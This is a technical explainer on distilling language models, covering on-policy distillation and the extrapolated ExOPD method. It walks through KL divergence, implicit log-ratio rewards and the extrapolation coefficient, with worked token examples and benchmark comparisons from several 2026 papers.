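# Staying close to the teacher while extrapolating past it in language model distillation

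## Distillation, teacher agreement and the reasons to go further

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of language models use it to pass the skills of a large model to a small one that costs less to run, or to combine several specialist models into one. Ordinarily, the student can at best become a good copy of the teacher. Since early 2026, several research groups have tried to train students that surpass their teachers. They take the change that post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model answers and reasons) made in the teacher, extend it in the same direction, and train the student toward the result.

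### Learning from text the teacher wrote

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far, together called the prefix, to compute a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to get probabilities. The software draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities.

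In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher generates responses and the student learns to predict each next token in them. If the teacher's full probability distribution over next tokens is available, the student can learn to match that instead, which provides more information than the single token the teacher sampled.

Either way, the student trains only on prefixes that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice ends up in. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a bound from older work on imitation learning. If a learner errs at a small rate ε in situations the expert visits, its total error over T steps can grow as fast as εT², because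 a mistake can come at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps after it. This is a worst case, and language models often recover from mistakes, but a reasoning response can run to thousands of tokens.

### Forward and reverse KL

To train a student toward a teacher one needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q:

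$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero only when P and Q agree everywhere, and it depends on their order. Forward KL puts the teacher first and averages the mismatch over the teacher's outputs, while reverse KL puts the student first and averages over the student's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tokens can come next in a solution, "so" and "but". The teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.99 and "but" 0.01, while the student gives each 0.5. Then:

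- Reverse KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), about 1.61 nats.
- Forward KL is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), about 0.64 nats.

Reverse KL is larger here because half the tokens the student produces are one that the teacher almost never produces. If the two models swap roles, the values swap too. The student then almost never produces a token that the teacher produces half the time, and forward KL penalises that much more heavily. A student too small to copy its teacher exactly will therefore learn a different distribution depending on which measure it minimises. Forward KL favours spreading probability over everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL favours concentrating it on some of those outputs.

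Training on teacher-written text amounts to minimising forward KL. On-policy distillation (OPD) trains on text the student wrote and usually minimises reverse KL. Song and Zheng point out that the direction of the KL and the source of the prefixes are separate choices, and some methods mix them.

### One step of on-policy distillation

The student samples a response to a prompt, and the training software records the log-probability of each token. The teacher then reads the finished response in a single pass. It writes nothing; the pass yields the log-probability that the teacher would have given each of the student's tokens. Subtraction gives every token $y_t$ a score,

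$$A_t=\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta,$$

where $\pi_T$ is the probability that the teacher gives to $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the response so far, and $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability for the same token at the same point. An update to the student's weights then raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The next response comes from the changed student.

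In the two-token example, "so" scores +0.68 and "but" scores −3.91. The student draws each half the time, so the average score is −1.61, which is the reverse KL with its sign flipped. The score of one sampled token is therefore an unbiased but noisy estimate of that average. Other implementations compare the student's most likely tokens at each position, or the entire vocabulary. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that sampling one token per position gave about the same accuracy as comparing the top 4, 16 or 64.

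In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a question describes ice cubes in a frying pan, and the right answer is zero because they melt. The student did arithmetic instead. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that opened the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it was entirely predictable from the preceding reasoning. The score measures whether the teacher would have written the same token at that point, rather than whether the token is correct.

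The method's main attraction is that it gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning (RL), the standard alternative, typically gives one reward per response. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who reached 67.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with 17,920 GPU hours of RL, and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

### The log-ratio as a reward

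RL often includes a restraint. The model earns a reward $r(x,y)$ for its response and pays a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually its own starting point:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

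$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cannot change which of two responses ranks higher. Someone who holds only the trained model and its starting point can therefore read off, up to a constant for each prompt, the reward that would have led from one to the other. In the example, let the 50–50 model be the starting point and the 99–1 model the result. The log-ratios are +0.68 for "so" and −3.91 for "but", and with β at 1, RL on exactly those rewards turns the one model into the other.

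Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, who credit this implicit reward to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, used it to rewrite on-policy distillation. Subtract the reference model's log-probability from both the teacher's and the student's, and the difference between teacher and student stays the same:

$$\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta=\big(\log\pi_T-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)-\big(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

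Averaged over the student's responses, the first bracket is the log-ratio reward and the second is the KL penalty for diverging from the reference model. Ordinary OPD is therefore RL with a reward on every token, and it weights the reward and the penalty equally. ExOPD gives the reward more weight, which moves the target past the teacher.

The reading is exact only if the teacher is the optimum of such a problem, starting from that reference model. Actual training runs stop short of the optimum. Yang and colleagues also apply the ratio to a teacher and a reference model of different sizes, where no training run connects the two. The ratio then shows only which tokens the teacher favours more than the reference model does. Even when the reading is exact, the log-ratio covers everything that post-training changed, so habits of length and phrasing count as "reward" along with better reasoning.

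### Two senses of alignment

In distillation papers, "alignment" means agreement between the student's and teacher's token probabilities. Li and colleagues track the share of the student's 16 most likely tokens that are also among the teacher's 16 most likely. In their successful runs, this share rose from about 72% to over 91%, and the shared tokens held 97–99% of the probability. In AI safety, "alignment" refers to whether a system's aims and conduct are what people intended. Here, *teacher alignment* means the agreement between token probabilities, and *safety behaviour* means conduct such as refusing harmful requests, being honest and staying within instructions. A student can have perfect teacher alignment and still help with harmful requests if its teacher does.

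Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view. That is true, but it doesn't show that the teacher is right, and a student can also learn to exploit the teacher's errors.

A student can get worse at a task while agreeing more with its teacher. Li and colleagues took JustRL-1.5B, a small model that RL had made much better at mathematics, and distilled it toward its own checkpoint from before the RL. It moved toward that teacher, as the objective requires, and lost essentially all of its gains. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was stronger than the student, but the student often got the training problems wrong. The KL kept falling, while accuracy on AIME 2024 changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points in three repeats of one set-up. The test has only 30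 problems, and the student's scores before distillation ranged from 40.0% to 46.7%, so the results are evidence for the direction of the change but not its size. The same training code raised a weaker student's score by 4.6 points on easier problems. The paper's explanation is that a teacher given a prefix that already contains an error tends to continue the error.

### When plain on-policy distillation works

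Li and colleagues found that a good student depends on two conditions besides the teacher's quality, though they tested only mathematics. One is that teacher and student reason in compatible ways. They distilled two teachers with broadly similar scores into the same base model (one with no post-training). The better student came from the teacher whose developers had applied RL directly to a base model, and whose most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's from the start.

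The other condition is that the teacher has something new to teach. R1-Distill-7B outscores R1-Distill-1.5B, but both were trained with the same recipe, and distilling the larger into the smaller produced almost no improvement. A 7B teacher with additional RL worked noticeably better. In the JustRL experiment, using R1-Distill-7B as the teacher lowered the student's performance to the same level as using the weak 1.5B checkpoint had, even though the 7B model scored slightly higher than the student at the start.

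It is less clear what this "something new" is, but it does not seem to be answers. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-1.5B only on problems that both of its candidate teachers had failed in a single attempt. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student's average over six benchmarks still rose from 25.5 to 31.6. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, the average ended at 24.9 even when the student trained on problems that both teachers had solved. They attribute the difference largely to where in a response a teacher spreads its probability over several continuations. A teacher altered to copy only that pattern from a successful teacher also improved the student.

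Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, put numbers on the gap between kinds of teacher:

| Teacher | Share of the accuracy gap closed | Average fall in the distillation loss |
|---|---|---|
| The student itself after further RL (2 runs) | 71–77% | 96% |
| A model with more parameters (5 runs) | 13–48% | 25% |

The 48% is for a larger teacher that had also gone through extra RL on mathematics. The same-sized teacher without the extra RL closed 14%, which fits Li and colleagues' second condition. The two groups disagree on the remedy. Li and colleagues rescued a failing run by first fine-tuning the student on teacher-written text. Zhao and colleagues saw no improvement in the two settings where they ran OPD after the same warm-up. This may be because Li and colleagues started from a base model, while Zhao and colleagues started from students that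 had already had post-training, but nobody has tested that.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the starkest mismatch between teacher strength and student performance. The strongest of its four teachers produced the worst student, which scored near 2% on AIME 2025. Distilled students clearly beat the undistilled base model when allowed few attempts per problem, but the base model nearly caught up when allowed many (up to 1,024). This suggests that OPD mostly helps a student find, in fewer attempts, solutions it could already find with many.

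The student also may not need to generate fresh responses throughout training. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the student write its responses once, before training, and reused them throughout. This worked better than fresh sampling in 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs, with the largest gains where the two models' most likely tokens overlapped least. In those pairs, the student's fresh responses tend to become longer and less like anything the teacher would write as training continues, so the teacher's scores on later tokens become poor guidance. Training on the initial student's responses also worked better than training on the teacher's, which still supports having the student practise on its own mistakes.

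### The teacher as a ceiling

If the loss is the distance to the teacher, the lowest possible loss is a copy of the teacher. A student may land slightly above by luck or through an imperfect match, but nothing in the objective pushes it there. In practice plain OPD ends near the teacher at best. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter model from a version of itself that had undergone RL on mathematics, and separately from a much larger model. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was:

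| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student after OPD | Student after ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, after RL | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |

ExOPD's training objective set a target past the teacher in both rows, but the student outscored its teacher only in the same-size row, so such a target does not guarantee a better score. Plain OPD left the other student 17 points short of its 30-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher's ability was therefore not what limited that student, and any gain from ExOPD there did not come from removing that limit. The teacher's ability limits the student mainly when the teacher was itself trained from the student model, which is also where plain distillation works best.

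Anyone can run the teacher on test problems before deciding to copy it, but extrapolating past the teacher gives up this check. The check doesn't guarantee that imitation will help, since Song and Zheng cite a constructed case in which moving toward a better teacher lowers the student's reward. The extrapolated target, however, exists only as a formula over two models' probabilities, and when training begins nobody has sampled or graded a response from it. Song and Zheng also note that a larger weight on the log-ratio adds no independent reward for the task. The method therefore relies on a guess that whatever improved the teacher over its reference model will keep helping when amplified.

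## How scaling the log-ratio moves the target past the teacher

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues turned this guess into a training method by adding one adjustable number to the on-policy distillation objective. Most later work on extrapolation starts from their formula.

### From the OPD loss to a weighted reward

Adding and subtracting the reference model's log-probability turned the OPD loss into RL with the log-ratio as the reward and a KL penalty for leaving the reference model, both at a weight of one. Yang and colleagues then free the weight on the reward:

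$$J_\lambda(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The weight λ is the extrapolation coefficient. Setting λ to 1 recovers OPD, and ExOPD uses one fixed value above 1 for every token. In standard RL notation, λ is 1/β, where β is the penalty coefficient, so raising λ from 1 to 1.25 is equivalent to keeping the reward unchanged and lowering β from 1 to 0.8.

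At λ = 1 the reference model cancels out of the formula, so any model could serve as the reference. At other values it remains, so the choice of reference model affects the result, and the software also has to run that model over every response.

### The target

To find the distribution that maximises this objective, write out the KL term and collect the logarithms:

$$J_\lambda(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\lambda\log\pi_T(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

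The first two terms are the logarithm of a product of powers. Dividing that product by its sum over all responses, $Z_\lambda(x)$, gives a proper probability distribution, which is the extrapolated target:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J_\lambda(\theta)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)+\log Z_\lambda(x).$$

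The last term does not depend on the student, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the student matches $\pi_\lambda$ exactly. Yang and colleagues give the solution without its normalising constant. The intermediate step appears in *GFD-OPD* (2026), which adapts the method to diffusion models.

In logarithms, the target is

$$\log\pi_\lambda=\log\pi_T+(\lambda-1)\big(\log\pi_T-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)-\log Z_\lambda.$$

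Apart from the constant, the target lies past the teacher on the line from the reference model through the teacher. At λ = 1.25, it is past the teacher by a quarter of the distance between the two models.

Yang and colleagues also rewrite the objective around the teacher:

$$J_\lambda(\theta)=(\lambda-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

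This form keeps the full OPD loss, which holds the student near the teacher. Extrapolation adds a reward of weight λ − 1 that pulls the student away, and only λ sets the balance between the two.

### When going further would be an improvement

Nothing in the algebra so far says that the target is better than the teacher at anything. *DreOPD* (2026), which applies extrapolation to flow-matching models (close relatives of diffusion models), shows that extrapolation does follow a reward $r$ under the condition given earlier, that the teacher is the exact optimum of RL with a KL penalty. Substituting that optimum into the target gives

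$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum of the same RL problem with the penalty coefficient reduced from β to β/λ. A λ of 1.25 would then give the model that RL would have reached with a penalty 20% weaker.

A similar result holds for single tokens, and *D^2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) uses it. Under the same kind of condition, ranking the candidate tokens at a given point by the teacher's log-ratio gives the same order as ranking them by long-run value, which counts both the reward and the penalty still to come. Raising the probability of the tokens with the highest log-ratios would then be a step toward a better policy.

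If the condition held exactly, a larger λ could never hurt, because the average reward under $\pi_\lambda$ changes with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward divided by β, which cannot be negative. But accuracy falls when λ is too high, as Yang and colleagues already saw at λ = 1.5. So either the log-ratio is not the reward that the benchmarks measure, or the student does not reach its target.

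The condition is doubtful in their case because they trained their teachers with a KL coefficient of 0.0. Without a KL penalty, the RL objective does not favor models close to the reference model, and any model that always answers correctly is optimal. Their teachers stayed near the starting point because training stopped after a few hundred small steps. The log-ratio is therefore not exactly a reward. It may still be a useful direction, but only experiments can show that.

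### The score for each token

In training, the student samples a response and the software scores each token, as in plain OPD. With all probabilities taken after the same prefix, define

$$a_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t)-\log\pi_T(y_t),\qquad r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t).$$

The first, $a_t$, is positive when the student gives the token more probability than the teacher does. The log-ratio $r_t$ is positive when the teacher gives it more than the reference model does. Taking the logarithm of the student's probability and subtracting that of the target gives, up to the constant, the token's cost:

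$$c_t=a_t-(\lambda-1)\,r_t$$

Training lowers the probability of tokens with a high cost. Policy-gradient software usually expects an advantage, which has the opposite sign because training raises the probability of tokens whose advantage is high. The advantage is

$$-c_t=-a_t+(\lambda-1)\,r_t,$$

that is, the OPD score plus λ − 1 times the log-ratio. At λ = 1.25, ExOPD simply adds a quarter of the log-ratio to every token's score.

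In their gradient formula, Yang and colleagues call the cost $c_t$ an "advantage". Software that treated it as one would push the student away from its target. Their earlier formula for plain OPD has the correct minus sign, so this looks like a slip in notation. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, call the same quantity a cost and negate it before the update, and *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) gives the advantage with the correct sign.

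The loss omits the normalising constant, but this does not change the average update. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*. The constant adds the same amount to the score of every candidate token at a given prefix, and these additions cancel on average because the probabilities sum to one.

Scoring tokens separately changes the objective slightly. A full gradient would count the losses of all later tokens as well as each token's own, because an early choice affects which prefixes come later. Yang and colleagues follow common practice and count only the token's own loss. The student then moves toward a separate target at each prefix, computed from the teacher's and reference model's next-token probabilities instead of their probabilities for whole responses. At λ = 1, both targets match the teacher. Above 1 they differ, because the whole-response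 target also favours tokens that lead to prefixes where the teacher and the reference model disagree more.

When the reference model is the student's own starting checkpoint, the two models are identical at the start of training, so $a_t=-r_t$ and the advantage is $\lambda r_t$. ExOPD's first update is therefore OPD's first update multiplied by λ. The methods diverge as the student approaches the teacher, because the OPD score shrinks toward zero and the extra term does not.

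### An example with three tokens

Suppose only three tokens can come next, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, while the reference model gives them 0.50, 0.4999 and 0.0001. The log-ratios are +0.34, −0.54 and +4.61. The third token is still rare under the teacher, but post-training made it a hundred times more likely.

To get the target at λ = 1.25, multiply each teacher probability by the ratio of teacher to reference raised to the power 0.25. That gives 0.761, 0.253 and 0.032, which sum to 1.046. Dividing by the sum gives about 73%, 24% and 3%. The same calculation for other values of λ gives:

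| λ | First token | Second token | Third token | KL divergence of the target from the teacher (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 50.0% | 49.99% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 39.1% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 1 (teacher) | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 72.8% | 24.2% | 3.0% | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 72.1% | 19.2% | 8.7% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 45.6% | 7.8% | 46.5% | 1.49 |

At λ = 1.25, the result looks like a modest continuation of what post-training did. The first token gains a little more probability, the second loses a little more, and the third is still rare. By λ = 2, the third token, which has a probability of only 1% under the teacher, is the most likely of the three, and the teacher's most likely token has lost a third of its probability. If λ kept growing, all the target's probability would eventually go to the token with the largest log-ratio, however rarely the teacher uses it.

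This happens because the exponent on the reference model, 1 − λ, is negative once λ exceeds 1. The formula then divides by the reference model's probability, and dividing by 0.0001 produces a very large number. The third token's large increase might be justified if the token opens a useful line of reasoning that the model almost never tried before post-training. It might equally come from a quirk of phrasing or an error in estimating a tiny probability, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases.

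The last column shows that λ is a poor control on the distance from the teacher. Between λ = 1.25 and λ = 2, the extra weight λ − 1 grows fourfold, while the divergence grows about eightyfold. At another prefix, where the teacher and the reference model nearly agree, a λ of 2 would hardly move the target.

The token scores show why the student does not stop at the teacher. If it matched the teacher exactly, OPD would score every token zero, but ExOPD at λ = 1.25 would give scores of +0.08, −0.14 and +1.15. The average update is zero only when all three scores are equal, which happens at the 73–24–3 target.

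### Values of λ between 0 and 1

With λ between 0 and 1, the target lies between the reference model and the teacher, which Yang and colleagues call reward interpolation. Both exponents are positive, so before rescaling the target is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. At λ = 0.5 the third token in the example gets 0.1%, whereas a simple average would give it about 0.5%. A token keeps much probability only if both models give it some. When λ is above 1, a low probability under the reference model instead raises a token's target probability.

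Yang and colleagues trained students at λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and found that accuracy and response length both rose steadily with λ, from the original student's level toward the teacher's. They suggest that developers who would accept somewhat lower accuracy for shorter, cheaper answers could adjust λ accordingly. In a sweep by Li, Chen and colleagues with R1-Distill-1.5B, most of the gain came by λ = 0.5. The student averaged 39.0 on three mathematics benchmarks before training, 50.2 after training at λ = 0.5, and 52.9 at both 0.75 and 1. Each setting was run only once, so the tie between 0.75 and 1 may be due to chance.

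### Passing a teacher of the same size

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, set to answer without a long separate thinking stage. Yang and colleagues used RL to train two teachers from it, one on 57,000 difficult mathematics problems and the other on 25,000 programming tasks. A response earned an outcome reward of 1 if its final answer was correct or its code passed every unit test, and 0 otherwise.

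They then distilled each teacher into the original Qwen3-4B, using the same problems and the original model as the reference. They compared λ values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The value 0 needs no training because its target is the student itself. Each distillation run took 50 steps of 1,024 responses.

For mathematics they averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February and November 2025 rounds of HMMT, another high-school competition, with 32 responses to each problem. For code they averaged over three sets of programming tasks (HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench), with four responses to each. A λ of 1.25 gave the best results, and they kept it for everything that followed:

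| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics teacher after 100 more RL steps | 46.9 | – |
| OPD from one teacher | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD from one teacher | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| OPD from both teachers | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| ExOPD from both teachers | 47.7 | 62.0 |

The lead over the mathematics teacher is 4.7 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.4 to 1.5 on the other three tests. Plain OPD, which does not aim past the teacher, also beat the teacher on AIME 2024, by 2.7 points, so a lead of that size on a 30-problem test is weak evidence. The lead over OPD is better evidence because it is between 1.1 and 2.0 points on all four tests. Yang and colleagues chose λ using the same benchmarks on which they report results, but they had only two values above 1 to choose from, so this can't have inflated the results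 much.

The row with 100 more RL steps is a control for the possibility that the teacher was undertrained and any further training would have helped as much. The extra RL gained 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 for ExOPD, even though it used twice as many responses as the ExOPD run at the listed batch sizes.

More RL could still improve the teacher, however. An appendix reports results for teachers trained for 1,200 steps. The mathematics teacher, originally trained for 500, scored 51.9 after the longer run, a gain of a little over 0.8 points per 100 additional steps, which is about the same rate as in the 100-step test. ExOPD therefore gained in 50 steps roughly what RL would have gained in more than 200, but the student still finished well below the longer-trained teacher. ExOPD's lead also shrank when it used the stronger teacher, to 52.2 against 51.9 in mathematics. The lead held up better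 in code, at 64.3 against 63.1.

### Two teachers at once

Yang and colleagues also merged the two specialist teachers into one student. They trained it on equal numbers of mathematics and programming problems, and the relevant teacher scored each response. The reference model was again the original Qwen3-4B, from which both teachers were trained, so each log-ratio measures the effect of one teacher's training.

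Plain OPD roughly preserved both skills, averaging 0.4 points above the mathematics teacher and 0.6 below the code teacher. ExOPD averaged 1.7 points above the mathematics teacher and 0.8 above the code teacher. Yang and colleagues report that it beat the relevant teacher on all seven benchmarks, though some of the margins are a few tenths of a point. With teachers trained for 1,200 steps, ExOPD still had higher averages, at 52.5 against 51.9 in mathematics and 64.4 against 63.1 in code, but it scored 0.2 points below its teacher on one of the HMMT rounds.

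Sun and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-4B experiments with the same kinds of teacher and the same λ. With a single mathematics teacher, ExOPD scored 47.5 and OPD 46.3, close to the original result. With a single code teacher, ExOPD scored 61.7, below OPD's 62.6, and the best fixed λ was 1.5. Sun and colleagues weight every programming task equally, whereas Yang and colleagues average the three benchmark scores. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement over code, because reweighting Yang and colleagues' scores by task still puts ExOPD ahead, at 64.1 to 63.0. With both teachers, ExOPD beat OPD by 0.6 points in mathematics and 0.9 in code.

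### When the student does not reach the teacher

The same-size setting is favourable in two ways. First, the student has the teacher's architecture and starts from the same checkpoint the teacher did, so some setting of its weights reproduces the teacher exactly. Plain OPD reaches or nearly reaches that point, so ExOPD extrapolates from about the teacher's level. Second, the reference model is the checkpoint RL started from, so the log-ratio contains only the changes RL made.

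Neither holds when a large model teaches a small one. In Yang and colleagues' runs with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, the reference model was the student's starting checkpoint. ExOPD beat OPD but left the 4-billion-parameter student at 45.3, below the teacher's 59.7. A 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 25.4 with ExOPD and 23.1 with OPD. OPD closed 61% of the larger student's initial gap to the teacher, and ExOPD closed 67%. For the smaller student, OPD closed 28% and ExOPD closed 33%. The larger student also scored lower than it had with the weaker teacher of its own size, despite training for twice as many steps.

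Having the same size is not enough by itself. Li, Chen and colleagues, who propose extrapolating a model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities, ran ExOPD at λ = 1.25 on four pairs in which RL had made the teacher from the student. They averaged each result over three training runs:

| Student | Before distillation | Teacher | OPD | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
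| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

ExOPD and plain OPD both finished below the teacher every time, and on three of the pairs plain OPD left the student worse than before. These runs therefore mostly test extrapolation on top of distillation that was already failing. Li, Chen and colleagues blame the noise in scores taken from single sampled tokens, which extrapolation amplifies. Their training steps used 16 responses each, compared with 1,024 for Yang and colleagues, and a larger batch averages out more of that noise. Yang and colleagues mention that larger batches of prompts gave smoother convergence in their preliminary runs. Batch size may explain part of the contradiction, although Li, Chen and colleagues did not vary it. Yang and colleagues' student also had more to gain, because RL had raised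 their mathematics teacher by about 30 points, compared with 3 to 16 here.

For large teachers and small students, Fang and colleagues provide three more tests, with one training run each:

| Teacher and student (parameters) | Before distillation | Teacher | OPD | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion to 4 billion | 19.6 | 77.8 | 27.6 | 32.1 |
| 4 billion to 1.7 billion | 4.8 | 34.7 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
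| 30 billion to 8 billion | 27.4 | 78.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 |

ExOPD scores far below the teacher in all three pairs, and in the last it is also 5 points below plain OPD. These students were base models, and Fang and colleagues cut off their training responses at 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the length that Yang and colleagues allowed, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In the last pair alone, the reference model was the student's starting point, because Fang and colleagues had no earlier checkpoint for the 30-billion-parameter teacher. The log-ratio then combines the effects of the teacher's post-training with every other difference between a 30-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, and ExOPD amplifies all of them.

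## Choosing the direction of extrapolation

The reference model determines which way the target moves from the teacher, except at λ = 1, where it has no effect. Two reasonable reference models can move the target in opposite directions.

Fang and colleagues give an example with two tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 30% and 70%. Before post-training it gave each 50%, so post-training made it favour the second token. The student starts at 10% and 90%, so it gives the first token a lower probability than the teacher does. At λ = 1.25, the first token's target probability is 26% if the reference is the teacher's checkpoint from before post-training, and 38% if it is the student's starting checkpoint, compared with the teacher's 30%.

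### The student's start or the teacher's

In Yang and colleagues' same-size experiments, the teachers and the student had started from the same checkpoint, so there was nothing to choose. With a larger teacher, the choice is between the student's starting checkpoint, $\pi_{S_0}$, and the teacher's checkpoint from before post-training, $\pi_{T_0}$. The student's checkpoint is always available, but the log-ratio against it has two parts:

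$$\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{S_0}}=\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{T_0}}+\log\frac{\pi_{T_0}}{\pi_{S_0}}$$

The first part is the change post-training made to the teacher, and the second is every older difference between the two models, including size and knowledge. For the first token in the example, the two parts are −0.51 and +1.61, so the older differences outweigh the post-training change and make the total positive.

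Yang and colleagues propose removing the second part by using $\pi_{T_0}$ as the reference, which they call reward correction. This leaves the implicit reward from the teacher's own post-training. The correction changes only the extra term that pushes the student past the teacher, and the pull toward the teacher stays the same.

Reward correction has two drawbacks. It needs a checkpoint that the teacher's developers may never have released, and the reference model that scores every response has to be the size of the teacher instead of the student.

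Yang and colleagues could not obtain the earlier checkpoint of their 30-billion-parameter teacher, so they tested the idea with their 4-billion-parameter mathematics and code specialists as teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. In both subjects, ExOPD scored higher with the teacher's earlier checkpoint as the reference than with the student's. However, these teachers are less than three times the size of the student, and the correction should matter most when the gap is large.

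Fang and colleagues' ExOPD runs fit the argument for reward correction, because the only run that did worse than plain OPD used the student's initial model as the reference. But their teacher-student pairs also differ in size, and the teachers differ in training. Yang and colleagues also got gains with the 30-billion-parameter teacher without using the correction.

The teacher's "earlier checkpoint" can also refer to different models. Yang and colleagues used the model their RL started from, which had already been through other post-training. Fang and colleagues used base models, so their log-ratios reflect everything the teacher learned about answering questions, along with any gain in reasoning.

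### Adding a small teacher's lesson to a stronger student

Reward correction still builds the target around the teacher, which is a poor choice if the teacher is weaker than the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker teacher because RL on a large model takes a lot of compute, since the model has to generate many responses during training. The paper instead runs RL on a small model and transfers the result to a larger one. Imitating the small model does not work for this. R1-Distill-7B scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, and plain OPD toward the smaller JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3%, lowered its score to about 50%.

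Their method, Direct-OPD, uses only the change that RL made in the small teacher. It takes the log-ratio between the teacher and the teacher's earlier checkpoint as the reward, and charges a KL penalty of strength α for moving away from the student's own starting point. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{S_0}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{T_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

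In the two-token example at α = 1, Direct-OPD multiplies the student's probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 by 0.6 and 1.4, which gives 4.5% and 95.5% after rescaling. The student already favoured the second token more than the teacher did, and Direct-OPD strengthens that preference. Plain OPD would have lowered the token's probability from 90% to 70%.

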